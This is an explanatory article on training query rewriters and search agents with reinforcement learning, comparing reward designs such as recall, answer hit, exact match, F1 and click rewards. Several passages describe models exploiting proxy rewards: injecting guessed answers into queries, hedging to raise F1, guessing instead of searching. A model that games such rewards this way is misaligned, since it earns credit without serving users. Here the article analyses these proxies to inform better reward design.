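# Training search-query generation with reinforcement learning from retrieval outcomes

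## How does a model learn to write search queries from their results?

Search-query generation means turning what a person wants to know into a query for a search engine. Researchers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this better with reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model writes a query, a search engine runs it, and a scoring program computes a reward from the documents returned or from the answer that followed.

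Two kinds of model are trained this way. A query rewriter turns a user's question into one or more search queries and leaves the answer to another model. A search agent reasons, issues queries over several turns, reads the results and then answers the question itself. Online shops also train rewriters, using what customers click and buy. In each case, what the user wanted is hard to measure, so the reward is a proxy that a program can check, and a model can earn more reward without serving the user any better.

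### From question to answer

A language model on its own answers from memory, which may be wrong or out of date. In retrieval-augmented answering, the user's question is turned into a query, a retriever returns documents for that query, and a reader (the language model that answers) receives the question and the documents. In the simplest version, the question itself is the query. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) adds a small rewriter that produces the query, with Bing as the retriever and ChatGPT as the main reader. Both stayed frozen, meaning that training did not change them. Outsiders could only send them text and get text back, so the query was the one part left to improve.

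Retrievers come in two main families. BM25 matches words, so a document scores well if it contains the query's words, especially the rare ones. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn queries and documents into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's, so "car" can find "automobile". *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on the same unaltered queries using NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that gives more credit to relevant documents ranked higher among the first ten. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, the dense retriever scored 82.5 and BM25 44.2, though that dense retriever had seen FEVER's training data. On three specialised slices of a web-search collection, BM25 matched or beat a dense retriever that had not seen the collection's training data. BM25 was also much faster. A full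 run over 5.42 million documents and 13,332 queries, including writing the queries, took 352 seconds with BM25 and 12,232 with a dense retriever.

A user's own wording is often a poor query. According to Jiang and colleagues, this is usually because people use different words from the documents, lack the vocabulary of the field, or cannot put a complicated need into a sentence. In an example from Ma's team, searching for the question "What 2000 movie does the song 'All Star' appear in?" returned nothing that contained the answer. A prompted large language model rewrote it as *movie "All Star" 2000*, which also failed. The trained rewriter wrote *2000 movie "All Star" song*, which retrieved the answer.

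Searching with the raw question can also slightly lower average accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, ChatGPT's answers exactly matched the reference 32.36% of the time without search and 30.47% of the time with the raw question as the search query.

The two rewritten queries about "All Star" differ by one word and a change of order. Ma and colleagues think the search engine misinterpreted the number 2000 in the first query, which is a reasonable guess about a single case. Nobody could have worked out from general principles which query would work better in Bing without trying both.

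### Why the search engine blocks ordinary training

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error in the output, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This gradient calculation works backwards from the error to the weights, and it requires every operation along the way to respond smoothly to small changes.

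Search results do not change smoothly with the query, so a model cannot learn to write queries by passing gradients back through the search engine. A query is made of whole words, and changing one either leaves the ranked list as it was or makes it jump. A commercial engine also runs on its owner's machines, so outsiders cannot compute gradients through it. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that end-to-end gradient training does not work here because search is not differentiable. *QueStER* (2025), which trains a model to write queries for BM25, adds that only a retrieval metric can judge the returned list, so the model gets no direct signal about how to change its query.

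Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy good queries. It pairs each question with an example query and raises the probability of each word of the example. No gradient has to pass through the search engine, because the target is text. The examples usually come from a larger model. Ma and colleagues had one rewrite their training questions, kept only the rewrites that led the reader to a correct answer, and used them to train T5-large, which has 770 million weights. They called the result modest. A model trained by imitation can at best match its teacher, and the teacher wrote its queries without access to the engine's responses. For this reason, *QREF* (2026), which trains a model to refine a search agent's queries, starts with imitation and then switches to RL.

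Reinforcement learning is the other way to avoid differentiating through the search engine. It uses the score a query earned and the probability with which the model wrote that query. Because that probability is a differentiable function of the model's weights, training can adjust the weights to raise it when the score is good and lower it when the score is bad. This requires no account of why one query scored better than another.

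Jiang and colleagues compared SFT, RL and the two combined on database queries, scoring each by the share of queries that returned the right result. On a benchmark called BIRD, a model with three billion weights reached 46.15% with SFT, 49.02% with RL alone and 50.52% with SFT followed by RL. On a second benchmark, Spider, the scores were 66.92%, 74.85% and 74.34%, so starting with SFT did not help there. These results are for databases, and a text search engine may behave differently.

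In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026), a search agent with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 43.9% correct over seven question sets before either SFT or RL, 55.2% after SFT on 6,300 examples from a stronger model, and 64.9% after RL. All the paper's RL runs started from the SFT model, so these results don't measure how well RL would have worked without SFT.

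### One round of trial and error

The loop has the same shape whether the model is a rewriter or an agent.

1. The current model writes several queries for the same question. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. One complete attempt, including any searches, is a rollout.
2. The retriever runs each query. Some teams use a live engine. Coelho's team trained against a stored snapshot of the web, which returns the same results every time, and switched to live search only for the final test.
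3. A program scores what happened. It may check the retrieved documents, the reader's answer, or both.
4. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse the attempt did than expected.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of attempts with a negative one less probable. Then the updated model writes fresh queries and the loop begins again.

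A run takes many rounds. Coelho and colleagues spent 84,500 rollouts on each of their training runs, and theirs were small models.

Without safeguards, a few lucky queries can change the model a lot, and in unintended ways. One of two common safeguards limits each update by clipping the credit for changing a token's probability. With the 20% limit that Jin and colleagues used, a rewarded token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it earns no further credit once its probability reaches 0.12.

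The other brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model with a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before RL began. Jiang and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

reward − β × log( probability of the query now / probability under the reference model )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made some query ten times as probable as it was. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.001, the value in *Search-R1*, the query loses about 0.002 from its reward. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, it loses 0.09. The first is barely a brake at all next to a reward of 1. Some recent work drops the term altogether, and the objective that Coelho's team gives for its search agents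 does not contain one.

### PPO and GRPO

Step 4 left open what "expected" means, and the two common algorithms differ mainly on this point.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward while the query is still being written. If the value model predicted 0.3 and the attempt earned 1, the advantage is about 0.7. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it adds to the memory and computing time required. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token and the value model has to predict it at all the earlier ones.

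Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. It has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the average of that group as the expectation. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the attempt receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective, which keeps this calculation simple.

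For the earlier question about "All Star", a query gets a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contain the answer and 0 if they do not. Ma's team reported the first three outcomes below, but the fourth query and its success are invented to fill the group.

| Query | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 movie "All Star" song | 1 | +1 |
| movie "All Star" 2000 | 0 | −1 |
| What 2000 movie does the song "All Star" appear in? | 0 | −1 |
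| film soundtrack "All Star" song 2000 | 1 | +1 |

The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing gives +1, −1, −1, +1. The next version of the model will be somewhat more likely to write the first and last queries and less likely to write the middle two. (Some implementations, such as the one in *ThinkPrior* (2026), divide by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation. The advantages then come to ±0.87.)

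If only one of the four queries had hit, its advantage would be +1.73 and that of each failure −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, but notes that without the division, questions the model almost always fails would count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

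It is not settled whether PPO or GRPO works better for search. Jin and colleagues trained four versions of their search agent with each algorithm. GRPO learned faster, because PPO's value model needs time to warm up, but GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs while PPO's stayed steady. On the final tests, PPO scored clearly higher for one version, with an average exact-match score of 0.431 against 0.350, and GRPO scored about 0.01 higher for each of the other three. They preferred PPO for its stability.

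### When every query in the group fails

Now suppose all four queries miss. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the four searches. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or define the result as zero, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) does.) The same happens when all four queries succeed. PPO can still learn from four failures because it compares each reward with a value model's prediction instead of the group mean. If the value model had predicted 0.3, all four queries would get an advantage of about −0.3 and become less probable, though nothing would point to a better query.

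Any KL penalty still applies to such a group and pulls the model back towards its starting point. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can make a model drift or even unlearn on hard questions.

Blank groups are common when groups are small. If the model succeeds on a question with probability *p*, all *K* attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability *p*ᴷ + (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With *K* = 4, that is one group in eight at *p* = 0.5 and about two in three at *p* = 0.1. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would cut the last figure to roughly one in a thousand. But every attempt by a search agent includes real searches, and Jin's team sampled 5 and Coelho's 4. Going up to 8 doubled the cost for Coelho's team and did not improve their agents' final accuracy.

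*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports what looks like the same problem outside search. GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but began to learn when the set grew to 1,000. Blank groups are a plausible cause, but nobody counted them in that experiment.

Coelho and colleagues put the blank groups back in the pool instead of discarding them and sampling other questions, reasoning that a question the model always fails today may be half solved in a hundred steps. By the end of training, about three quarters of the usable groups came from questions that had earlier been blank. About 40% of these were questions the model had once always got right and now sometimes missed, and the rest were questions it had learned to solve. With the same number of rollouts, the average rose from 64.9% to 66.0% for the smaller agent and from 68.7% to 71.3% for the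 four-billion-parameter agent. These gains are small, but they required no extra searches.

A warm start with SFT plausibly helps for the same reason, since a model that already succeeds sometimes produces mixed groups from the first round. A finer-grained score also helps. If four queries find 0%, 10%, 10% and 30% of the relevant documents, a pass-or-fail reward scores them all as failures. With the percentages as rewards, the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61, which give the model a direction to move in. The best of four poor queries gets a push as strong as an outright success would, because GRPO's advantages depend only on the ranking and relative spacing of rewards within the group.

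## What does each kind of reward measure?

What a model learns depends on what its reward measures. The reward can be based on the documents a query returned, the answer a reader wrote with them, or what people did with the results. Any of these can apply to a whole attempt or to a single search within it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) calls a reward for a single search a process-level reward.

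### Documents judged relevant

Recall and NDCG both need a list of the documents that are relevant to each question. Recall@K is the share of that list that appears in the first K results:

Recall@K = relevant documents among the first K results ÷ all relevant documents

The order of those K results affects NDCG@K but not recall. A relevant document at rank *i* contributes 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), and dividing the total by the highest total any ranking could reach gives a score between 0 and 1. If a question has one relevant document, NDCG@10 is 1 when that document comes first, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0 when eleventh.

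In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang and colleagues adjusted both NDCG and recall for training. They computed NDCG over the first 3,000 results because too many queries would have scored 0 with a shorter list. A single relevant document at rank 3,000 still gives a score of about 0.09. For literature search, they gave 5 points for recall of at least 0.7, 4 for at least 0.5, and so on down to 0.1 for at least 0.05, with −3.5 for anything lower. A query that finds 70% of the relevant documents therefore gets the same reward as one that finds them all.

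Once the labels exist, computing this reward takes one search and no reader. Making the labels takes more work, because somebody has to read documents and judge them. Jiang's team used work that medical reviewers had already done, counting a study as relevant if the corresponding review cited it. One of their queries, on pain relief after childbirth, has three relevant studies, and another, on a drug meant to reduce blood transfusions, has 27.

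A relevant document that nobody labelled counts as irrelevant, so a query that finds one earns no reward for it. *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese collection for testing passage search, used human annotators to reduce such gaps, but missing labels still explained about 14.8% of the apparent errors of its best model for reordering search results.

Recall is also unaffected by the number of irrelevant documents a query returns. A query that returns five relevant studies among 3,000 results has the same Recall@3,000 as one that returns only those five. That may suit a medical reviewer who will screen every result, but a reader model can process only a limited amount of text.

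### Answer hit

Answer hit needs no judged documents, only a reference answer. Ma and colleagues defined it as

Hit = 1 if the reference answer appears in the retrieved text, −1 if it does not

The answer-matching reward in *DeepRetrieval* depends on the rank of the first document that contains the answer. It gives 5 points for a rank within the first 5, 4 within the first 20, and so on down to 0.1 within the first 3,000, with −3.5 beyond that. Searching documents for a string takes almost no compute, and there are large public collections of questions with known answers, such as Natural Questions, which supplied 79,168 training questions.

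A passage can contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of the cases, the passages gave no evidence for it. The sample is tiny, but examples are easy to find. One question that Jiang's team used asks for another term for "the pivot mounting", and the reference answer is "trunnion". The first hit is a paragraph on hydraulic cylinders that lists clevises, trunnion mounts and spherical bearings as common pivot mounts, but doesn't show which of the three is the answer.

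Short answers make this worse. For a question about the number of the Star Trek film *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two", so many irrelevant pages would count as hits. The check can also reject correct passages. If the reference answer is "3 kg", a passage that gives the weight as "3 kilograms" counts as a miss.

Answer hit can also reward guessing. Language models sometimes add facts from their own memory to a query, which Jiang's team calls knowledge injection. If the added fact is the answer, the retriever looks for passages that contain it. A correct guess can then produce a hit even if the passages would not have led anyone to the answer.

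### Correctness of the answer

The next option is to let the reader write its answer and score that. Exact match (EM) is the strictest version:

EM = 1 if the normalised answer equals any of the normalised reference answers, 0 otherwise

Normalising means steps such as lowercasing and removing punctuation, as in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025). F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the definition from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall *R* (of words this time, not documents) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

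F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" has an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.8. "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5, although she is the wrong person. F1 also rewards hedging. If exactly one of two one-word answers is right and both are equally likely, picking one earns 0.5 on average, while listing both always earns 0.67. This may partly explain why training on F1 produced slightly longer answers than training on EM in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026).

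A search agent must also write its queries in a fixed format so that a program can find and run them. Some teams therefore add a format reward, which *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) examines alongside the outcome reward. One of the rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) combines a format check with F1. An answer that shares no word with the reference earns 0.1 if the output is well formed and 0 if it is not, and every other answer earns its F1. If the reference is "Paris", a 40-word answer that includes "Paris" earns about 0.05, half as much as a well-formed wrong answer.

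Exact match (EM) rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In *s3* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025), three students marked 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and EM accepted only 15.8% of the ones they marked right. Most of those answers were probably full sentences. An agent trained on EM learns to reply with only the short answer, so EM rejects far fewer of its correct answers. Across six question sets, the seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 43.6% on EM and 52.7% on a more lenient measure that also accepts any answer containing the reference.

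A reader can also be right without any help from the query. With no documents at all, the language model Claude 3 Haiku answered 76.5% of the questions in a trivia collection correctly on the lenient measure. On that collection, most queries would earn the reward even if they found nothing useful, as long as the documents didn't mislead the reader. Conversely, a good query can go unrewarded because the reader fails to use the evidence it found. *SPAGHETTI* (2024) examines 388 wrong answers from a question-answering system that draws on several kinds of source. The retrieved evidence contained the right answer in 154 of these cases and appeared to lack it in the other 234. The paper calls the second figure an overestimate because the check searched only for the answer's exact text.

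Reference answers also go out of date. Natural Questions gives the longest-serving justice on the US Supreme Court as Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. An agent that searched today's web and answered correctly would score 0. An agent would also score 0 if it chose a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question but the reference answer didn't cover that reading.

### Gain over plain retrieval

Many questions need no clever query, because searching with the question itself already leads the reader to the right answer. In *s3*, Jiang and colleagues subtract that starting point:

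Gain = accuracy with the documents the model found − accuracy with the documents the plain question found

Accuracy is 0 or 1 for each question, so the gain is 1 if the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. Computing the gain takes one extra reader run per question, done once before training.

*s3* then removes every question that plain retrieval had already solved, which cuts the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. The second term is 0 for all the remaining questions, so the reward is ordinary accuracy on hard questions and is never −1. Training therefore contains no case in which a new query ruins a good plain search. The *s3* model starts every attempt by searching with the plain question, which should limit the damage, but it then chooses which documents to keep and may drop the useful one.

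Gain also misses whatever its underlying accuracy measure misses. Which questions count as hard depends on the retriever and reader the team used.

### Clicks and purchases

An online shop has no reference answers, but it has logs of what shoppers did. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Matters*, describe a reward for rewriting queries at the Chinese retailer JD.com. One part of it looks at the products that shoppers clicked after the original query:

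Click reward = sum of the weights of the clicked products that the rewritten query retrieves

The weight is 3 for a product in the top 30% of the results, 2 for one in the top 70% and 1 for one further down. If shoppers had clicked three products, and the rewrite put one near the top and one in the middle but missed the third, it would earn 5.

Two other measurements go with it. The increment is the number of products that only the rewrite finds, divided by the number that the original query finds. The relevance term multiplies together the scores that JD's existing relevance model gives the retrieved products, judged against the original query. The three combine as

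relevance × increment + click reward

Because the relevance scores are multiplied together, one off-topic product can sharply lower the whole term, and ten products scoring 0.9 each give only 0.35. Other factors in the full reward favour rewrites that are short and worded differently from the original query.

The shop collects click data anyway, and Dai's team used 36,000 queries with their clicked products for RL. But rare queries get few clicks, and shoppers can click only on products the shop showed them, so a rewrite earns no click reward for finding a better product that nobody has seen. The increment gives some credit for new products, but only to the extent that the relevance model scores them as relevant. Shoppers may also click on a product just because its picture is attractive. Including purchases in the same sum would give stronger evidence, but purchases are rarer and don't show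 whether the buyer was happy with the product.

### The verdict of a judge model

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output according to written instructions. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) gives the general form:

Judge reward = average, over a set of criteria, of the judge's score for the output on each criterion

*s3* uses the judge more narrowly, only when a program does not find the reference answer's text in the answer. The judge then decides whether the answer contains the reference in another form, such as "twenty-five" for "25". Together the two checks accepted 96.4% of the answers that the students had accepted. The text check alone would accept "That statement is not true" when the reference is "true", so Jiang and colleagues removed yes/no and true/false questions from training. An answer that named several candidates, including the right one, would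 still pass.

*RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* (2025) uses a judge model to simulate whether shoppers would click on products, add them to the basket and buy them. The judge can score any rewrite, including one that no shopper has tried. But the score measures a language model's predictions about shoppers, and real shopper behaviour does not correct them during training.

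Using a model to judge answers adds computing time. Jiang and colleagues timed one training step for 120 questions on the same five GPUs. It took 1.3 minutes for *DeepRetrieval*, which scores only documents, and 5.7 minutes for *s3*, which needs a frozen model to write answers and judge them. *s3* may also be slower partly because it searches several times per question. *SearchGym* (2026) trained on F1 and used a 72-billion-parameter judge only for evaluation.

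### Three queries for one question

An invented example shows how far these rewards can diverge. The question is "When did the Kelver Bridge open?", the reference answer is 1932, and five documents are relevant. Searching with the question itself already leads the reader to the right answer. The model in training then tries three queries of its own:

- Query A, *Kelver Bridge opening year*, finds four of the five documents, and the reader answers 1932.
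- Query B, *Kelver Bridge opened 1932*, contains a date guessed from memory. It finds one of the five documents, and the reader answers 1932.
- Query C, *Kelver Bridge history construction opening*, finds all five, along with a page about an older bridge on the same site. The reader answers 1874.

The table gives each query's reward, followed in brackets by its GRPO advantage, which is positive if training would make the query more likely.

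| Reward | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 (+0.39) | 0.2 (−1.37) | 1.0 (+0.98) |
| Answer hit | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| EM | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| Gain over plain retrieval | 0 (+0.71) | 0 (+0.71) | −1 (−1.41) |

Recall gives Query C the highest reward, although it is the only query that led to a wrong answer. The points system from *DeepRetrieval* would give 5 to both A and C and 0.5 to B, so it would reinforce A and C equally. Answer hit gives all three queries the same reward, because each retrieved a document containing "1932", so the model learns nothing from the group.

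EM rewards A and B equally, so a model trained on it would learn to guess as readily as to search, at least on questions where its guesses are usually right. When a wrong guess misleads the reader, EM falls to 0 and training discourages that guess.

Gain gives the same advantages as EM, because it subtracts 1 from all three rewards and GRPO only compares rewards within the group. The two differ in practice because *s3* filters out questions that plain retrieval already solves. This question is one of them, so it would never enter training, and the model would not learn to avoid Query C.

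The best query depends on who is searching. C is best for a historian who wants everything written about the bridge. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date gets it from A or B, but A also returns four documents to check it against. Adding recall and EM gives A, B and C rewards of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0, with advantages of +1.37, −0.39 and −0.98, so training makes only A more likely. Computing this reward requires both judged documents and a reader.

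## How is a small query rewriter trained in front of a search engine and reader that stay fixed?

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that could rewrite queries only by selecting words. The system ran the user's query through a BM25 search engine and collected candidate words from the query and the first 300 words of the top seven Wikipedia articles. The network gave each candidate a probability, the chosen words formed a second query, and the reward was that query's Recall@40.

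Nogueira and Cho trained the rewriter with REINFORCE, a predecessor of PPO that does not limit the size of each update. A second network predicted the reward, as PPO's value model does. In early runs, the rewriter soon became almost certain about a few words and stopped trying others, so they added a small bonus for keeping its word probabilities spread out.

They tested it on three tasks: finding the paragraphs that belong under a Wikipedia heading, the article that answers a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the papers that a given paper cites. The figures are Recall@40 in percent.

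| Task | Original query | Supervised network | RL network | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia headings | 43.6 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| *Jeopardy!* clues | 23.4 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 42.4 |
| Citations | 12.9 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 24.6 |

Nogueira and Cho report a relative improvement of 5 to 20% over strong baselines. The improvement is 6 to 8% over the supervised network, and 10%, 44% and 17% over the original query. The supervised network learned from labels that marked whether each word helped when it was added to the query on its own. RL scored the whole query, so it could also reward words that help only in combination.

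Nogueira and Cho estimated the ceiling by splitting the test questions into small groups, training a fresh model on each group until its reward stopped rising, and averaging the results. Each model more or less memorised which words work for its questions. The RL network covered 35%, 54% and 19% of the distance from the original query to this ceiling. They call the estimate conservative because RL may have missed better queries. But a new question comes without labels, so some of the remaining gap is probably out of reach for any model.

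The rewriter produced clumsy queries, such as "Daikon Cultivation root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves" for "Daikon Cultivation". Recall does not penalise useless words, so the best network averaged 47 words per query and often included "the". A version that chose its words one at a time, with a memory of those already chosen, averaged 15 words, and its recall was at most half a point lower.

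The added words also depended on the task. For "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the network trained on quiz clues added names such as "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug", while the one trained on citations added "library" and "arts center". Nogueira and Cho explain that names are more likely to be the answer to a quiz clue, whereas a citation search needs varied documents.

### Rewrite-Retrieve-Read

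Ma and colleagues' method, Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, places a small rewriter in front of Bing and ChatGPT. The rewriter can generate any query, whereas Nogueira and Cho's network chooses words from a list.

Training begins with a warm-up in which T5-large learns to imitate the ChatGPT rewrites that led to a correct answer. This filter kept 37,500 of 90,400 questions from HotpotQA, 8,600 of 19,400 from AmbigNQ (questions reworded to remove ambiguity) and 6,000 of 13,000 from PopQA (many about obscure subjects). Many of the surviving rewrites may have had little to do with the correct answer, since ChatGPT answers between 32% and 42% of the test questions in these sets without search.

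PPO then takes over. The rewriter writes a query, Bing runs it, ChatGPT answers, and the reward for the three question-answering sets is

reward = EM + λ₁ × F1 + λ₂ × Hit

with both weights set to 1 and Hit worth +1 or −1. The possible rewards for a fully right or fully wrong answer are:

| Reader's answer | Answer in the retrieved text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 3 |
| Right | No | 1 |
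| Wrong | Yes | 1 |
| Wrong | No | −1 |

The hit term, which depends on whether the retrieved text contains the answer, can change the reward by two points, as much as EM and F1 combined. A query therefore gets the same reward if it retrieves the answer but the reader gets the question wrong, or if it misses the answer but the reader already knew it. Training pushes the rewriter as strongly to retrieve the answer's text as to get the question answered.

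A KL penalty keeps the rewriter close to its warmed-up version. The penalty's strength starts at 0.001, then rises by up to 2% at a time when the rewriter has drifted further than a set target and falls by up to 2% when it has drifted less.

### What the trained rewriter gained

The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, with ChatGPT as the reader.

| Query | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
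| No search | 32.36 | 42.10 | 41.94 |
| The question itself | 30.47 | 45.80 | 43.20 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 32.80 | 46.40 | 46.00 |
| Rewritten by the trained T5 | 34.38 | 47.80 | 45.72 |

The trained T5 rewriter beat the plain question on all three datasets and beat ChatGPT on two, though the margins were small. On PopQA, ChatGPT led by two of 714 questions. On AmbigNQ, T5 led by 14 questions in 1,000, which could easily be luck. T5's 1.6-point lead on HotpotQA is more convincing because that test set has about 7,400 questions, but rewriting and searching together gained only two points there over not searching at all.

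Still, the small 770-million-weight model wrote search queries about as well as ChatGPT did when ChatGPT was the reader.

Retrieval improved more than the answers did. On AmbigNQ, the retrieved text contained the answer for 76.4% of questions with the plain question as the query, 77.5% with ChatGPT's rewrites and 82.2% with T5's. Exact match rose only 2.0 points from the plain question to T5's rewrites. This is partly because the reader, ChatGPT, matched the reference only 58.4% of the time even when the retrieved text contained the answer, so 5.8 extra hits per hundred questions could be expected to add at most 3.4 points.

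How the system read Bing's results mattered more than the rewriter. Ma's team tried using the short extracts from Bing's results page, and also tried downloading the full pages and keeping the paragraphs with the highest BM25 scores. With the plain question as the query on AmbigNQ, switching from extracts to full pages raised the hit ratio from 61.1% to 76.4% and exact match from 38.70% to 45.80%. With extracts, searching was worse than not searching. The AmbigNQ rewriter was trained on full pages, but its queries also helped with extracts, raising the hit ratio to 73.4%.

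On PopQA the rewriter could also write "None" to have the reader answer without search. This makes sense if the reader knows the answer and irrelevant pages might mislead it. Ma's team used F1 to measure the overlap between the questions each rewriter marked "None" and those ChatGPT could answer without search. ChatGPT scored 71.9% as rewriter and T5 scored 67.1%. When the comparison covered only the questions that ChatGPT got right without search and wrong with it, the scores were 78.7% and 77.4%.

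Ma and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT stayed ahead of T5 on PopQA because it was both rewriter and reader. It was deciding whether its own memory was good enough, while T5 had to learn the limits of another model's memory from rewards. This explanation is plausible, but the gap was only two questions and may be due to chance.

Rewriters were also trained for multiple-choice exam questions, with exact match as the only reward and Vicuna-13B, an open model weaker than ChatGPT, as the reader. The trained rewriter did better than searching with the original question in all four subject groups, and better than the prompted ChatGPT rewriter in two of them.

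### Why train the rewriter and leave the rest alone

The method works with commercial products that only take in and return text. T5-large is small enough to fine-tune with little compute, and in use it writes one short query per question, whereas an agent may call a large model many times. A large model can rewrite queries without training, but this adds a call to it for every user question.

Ma and colleagues trained their rewriter on each question set separately, and they acknowledge that it transfers less readily to a new task than a prompted model, which needs only a new prompt. A rewriter trained with one reader might also work poorly with another, but their experiments do not settle this.

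*s3* (Jiang et al.) provides some evidence on the last point. Its trained model, called the searcher, has seven billion weights and can search several times and choose documents as well as rewrite queries. A frozen language model, the reader, still writes the answer. One example question asks for the year of a film about the inventor of a solar house made of materials such as earth-packed tyres. Searching with the question itself finds pages about these houses, called Earthships, and about their inventor, but no film. The searcher marks the search as incomplete and writes a new query, "What year was the film made about the inventor of Earthship?" The results include *Garbage Warrior*, a 2007 film. The searcher keeps two documents about it and stops, and the reader answers correctly.

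The reward is the gain over plain retrieval, which equals ordinary accuracy on the hard questions kept for training. PPO ran for 20 steps of 120 questions each, 2,400 in total. Training took 114 minutes. On the same hardware, DeepRetrieval took 2,080 minutes, and Search-R1, which trained on about 170,000 questions, took 3,780.

The table shows average accuracy over six question sets, using the check that accepts differently worded answers. Only the documents given to the frozen reader differ between rows. Search-R1 is used only as a source of documents, and its own answers are discarded.

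| Source of the documents | Qwen2.5-7B reads | Qwen2.5-14B reads | Claude 3 Haiku reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, dense retriever | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| *s3* | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

The searcher was trained with only the 14-billion-parameter reader. It improved on plain retrieval by 7.0 points with that reader and by slightly more with the other two, so the training transferred, at least among these three readers.

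### The objection to training search and answering together

Search-R1 trains one model to search and to answer. Jiang and colleagues object that a higher score may therefore come from better searches or from answers that fit the expected format. Search-R1 also requires full access to the answering model, which rules out commercial models as readers.

Their own results support the first complaint. The 7B version of Search-R1 averaged 52.7% on the lenient check when it answered for itself, while an untrained Qwen2.5-7B reading the documents Search-R1 had found averaged 54.0%. Training the answering half had therefore gained nothing on this measure. On exact match, Search-R1 scored 43.6% and the untrained reader 17.3%, because Search-R1 had learned to reply with a bare phrase.

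Exact match is a bad reward if the reader replies in sentences. When Jiang's team trained *s3* with exact match as the reward, average accuracy was 50.5%, slightly below plain retrieval.

The claim that *s3* searches better than Search-R1 is weaker. *s3* leads by only one or two points, and on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, Search-R1's documents were better with all three readers. The main version of *s3* was given eight documents per search and kept up to three. When it was given only three, it averaged 57.9% with Claude 3 Haiku, against 57.8% for Search-R1.

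*s3* needs less training data, but some of that saving may come from how its questions were selected and not from leaving the reader frozen. The 2,400 questions came from a pool already filtered using the reader, and the team did not train Search-R1 on the same sample. *s3* also did better on most of the question sets after 300 training steps than after 20.

Two design choices could explain part of the result. Skipping the initial search with the plain question cut accuracy from 62.4% to 57.0% on HotpotQA and from 26.2% to 20.9% on MuSiQue. Skipping document selection raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other four. It also made the reader's input 2.6 to 4.2 times as long, so the benefit of selection is mostly shorter inputs.

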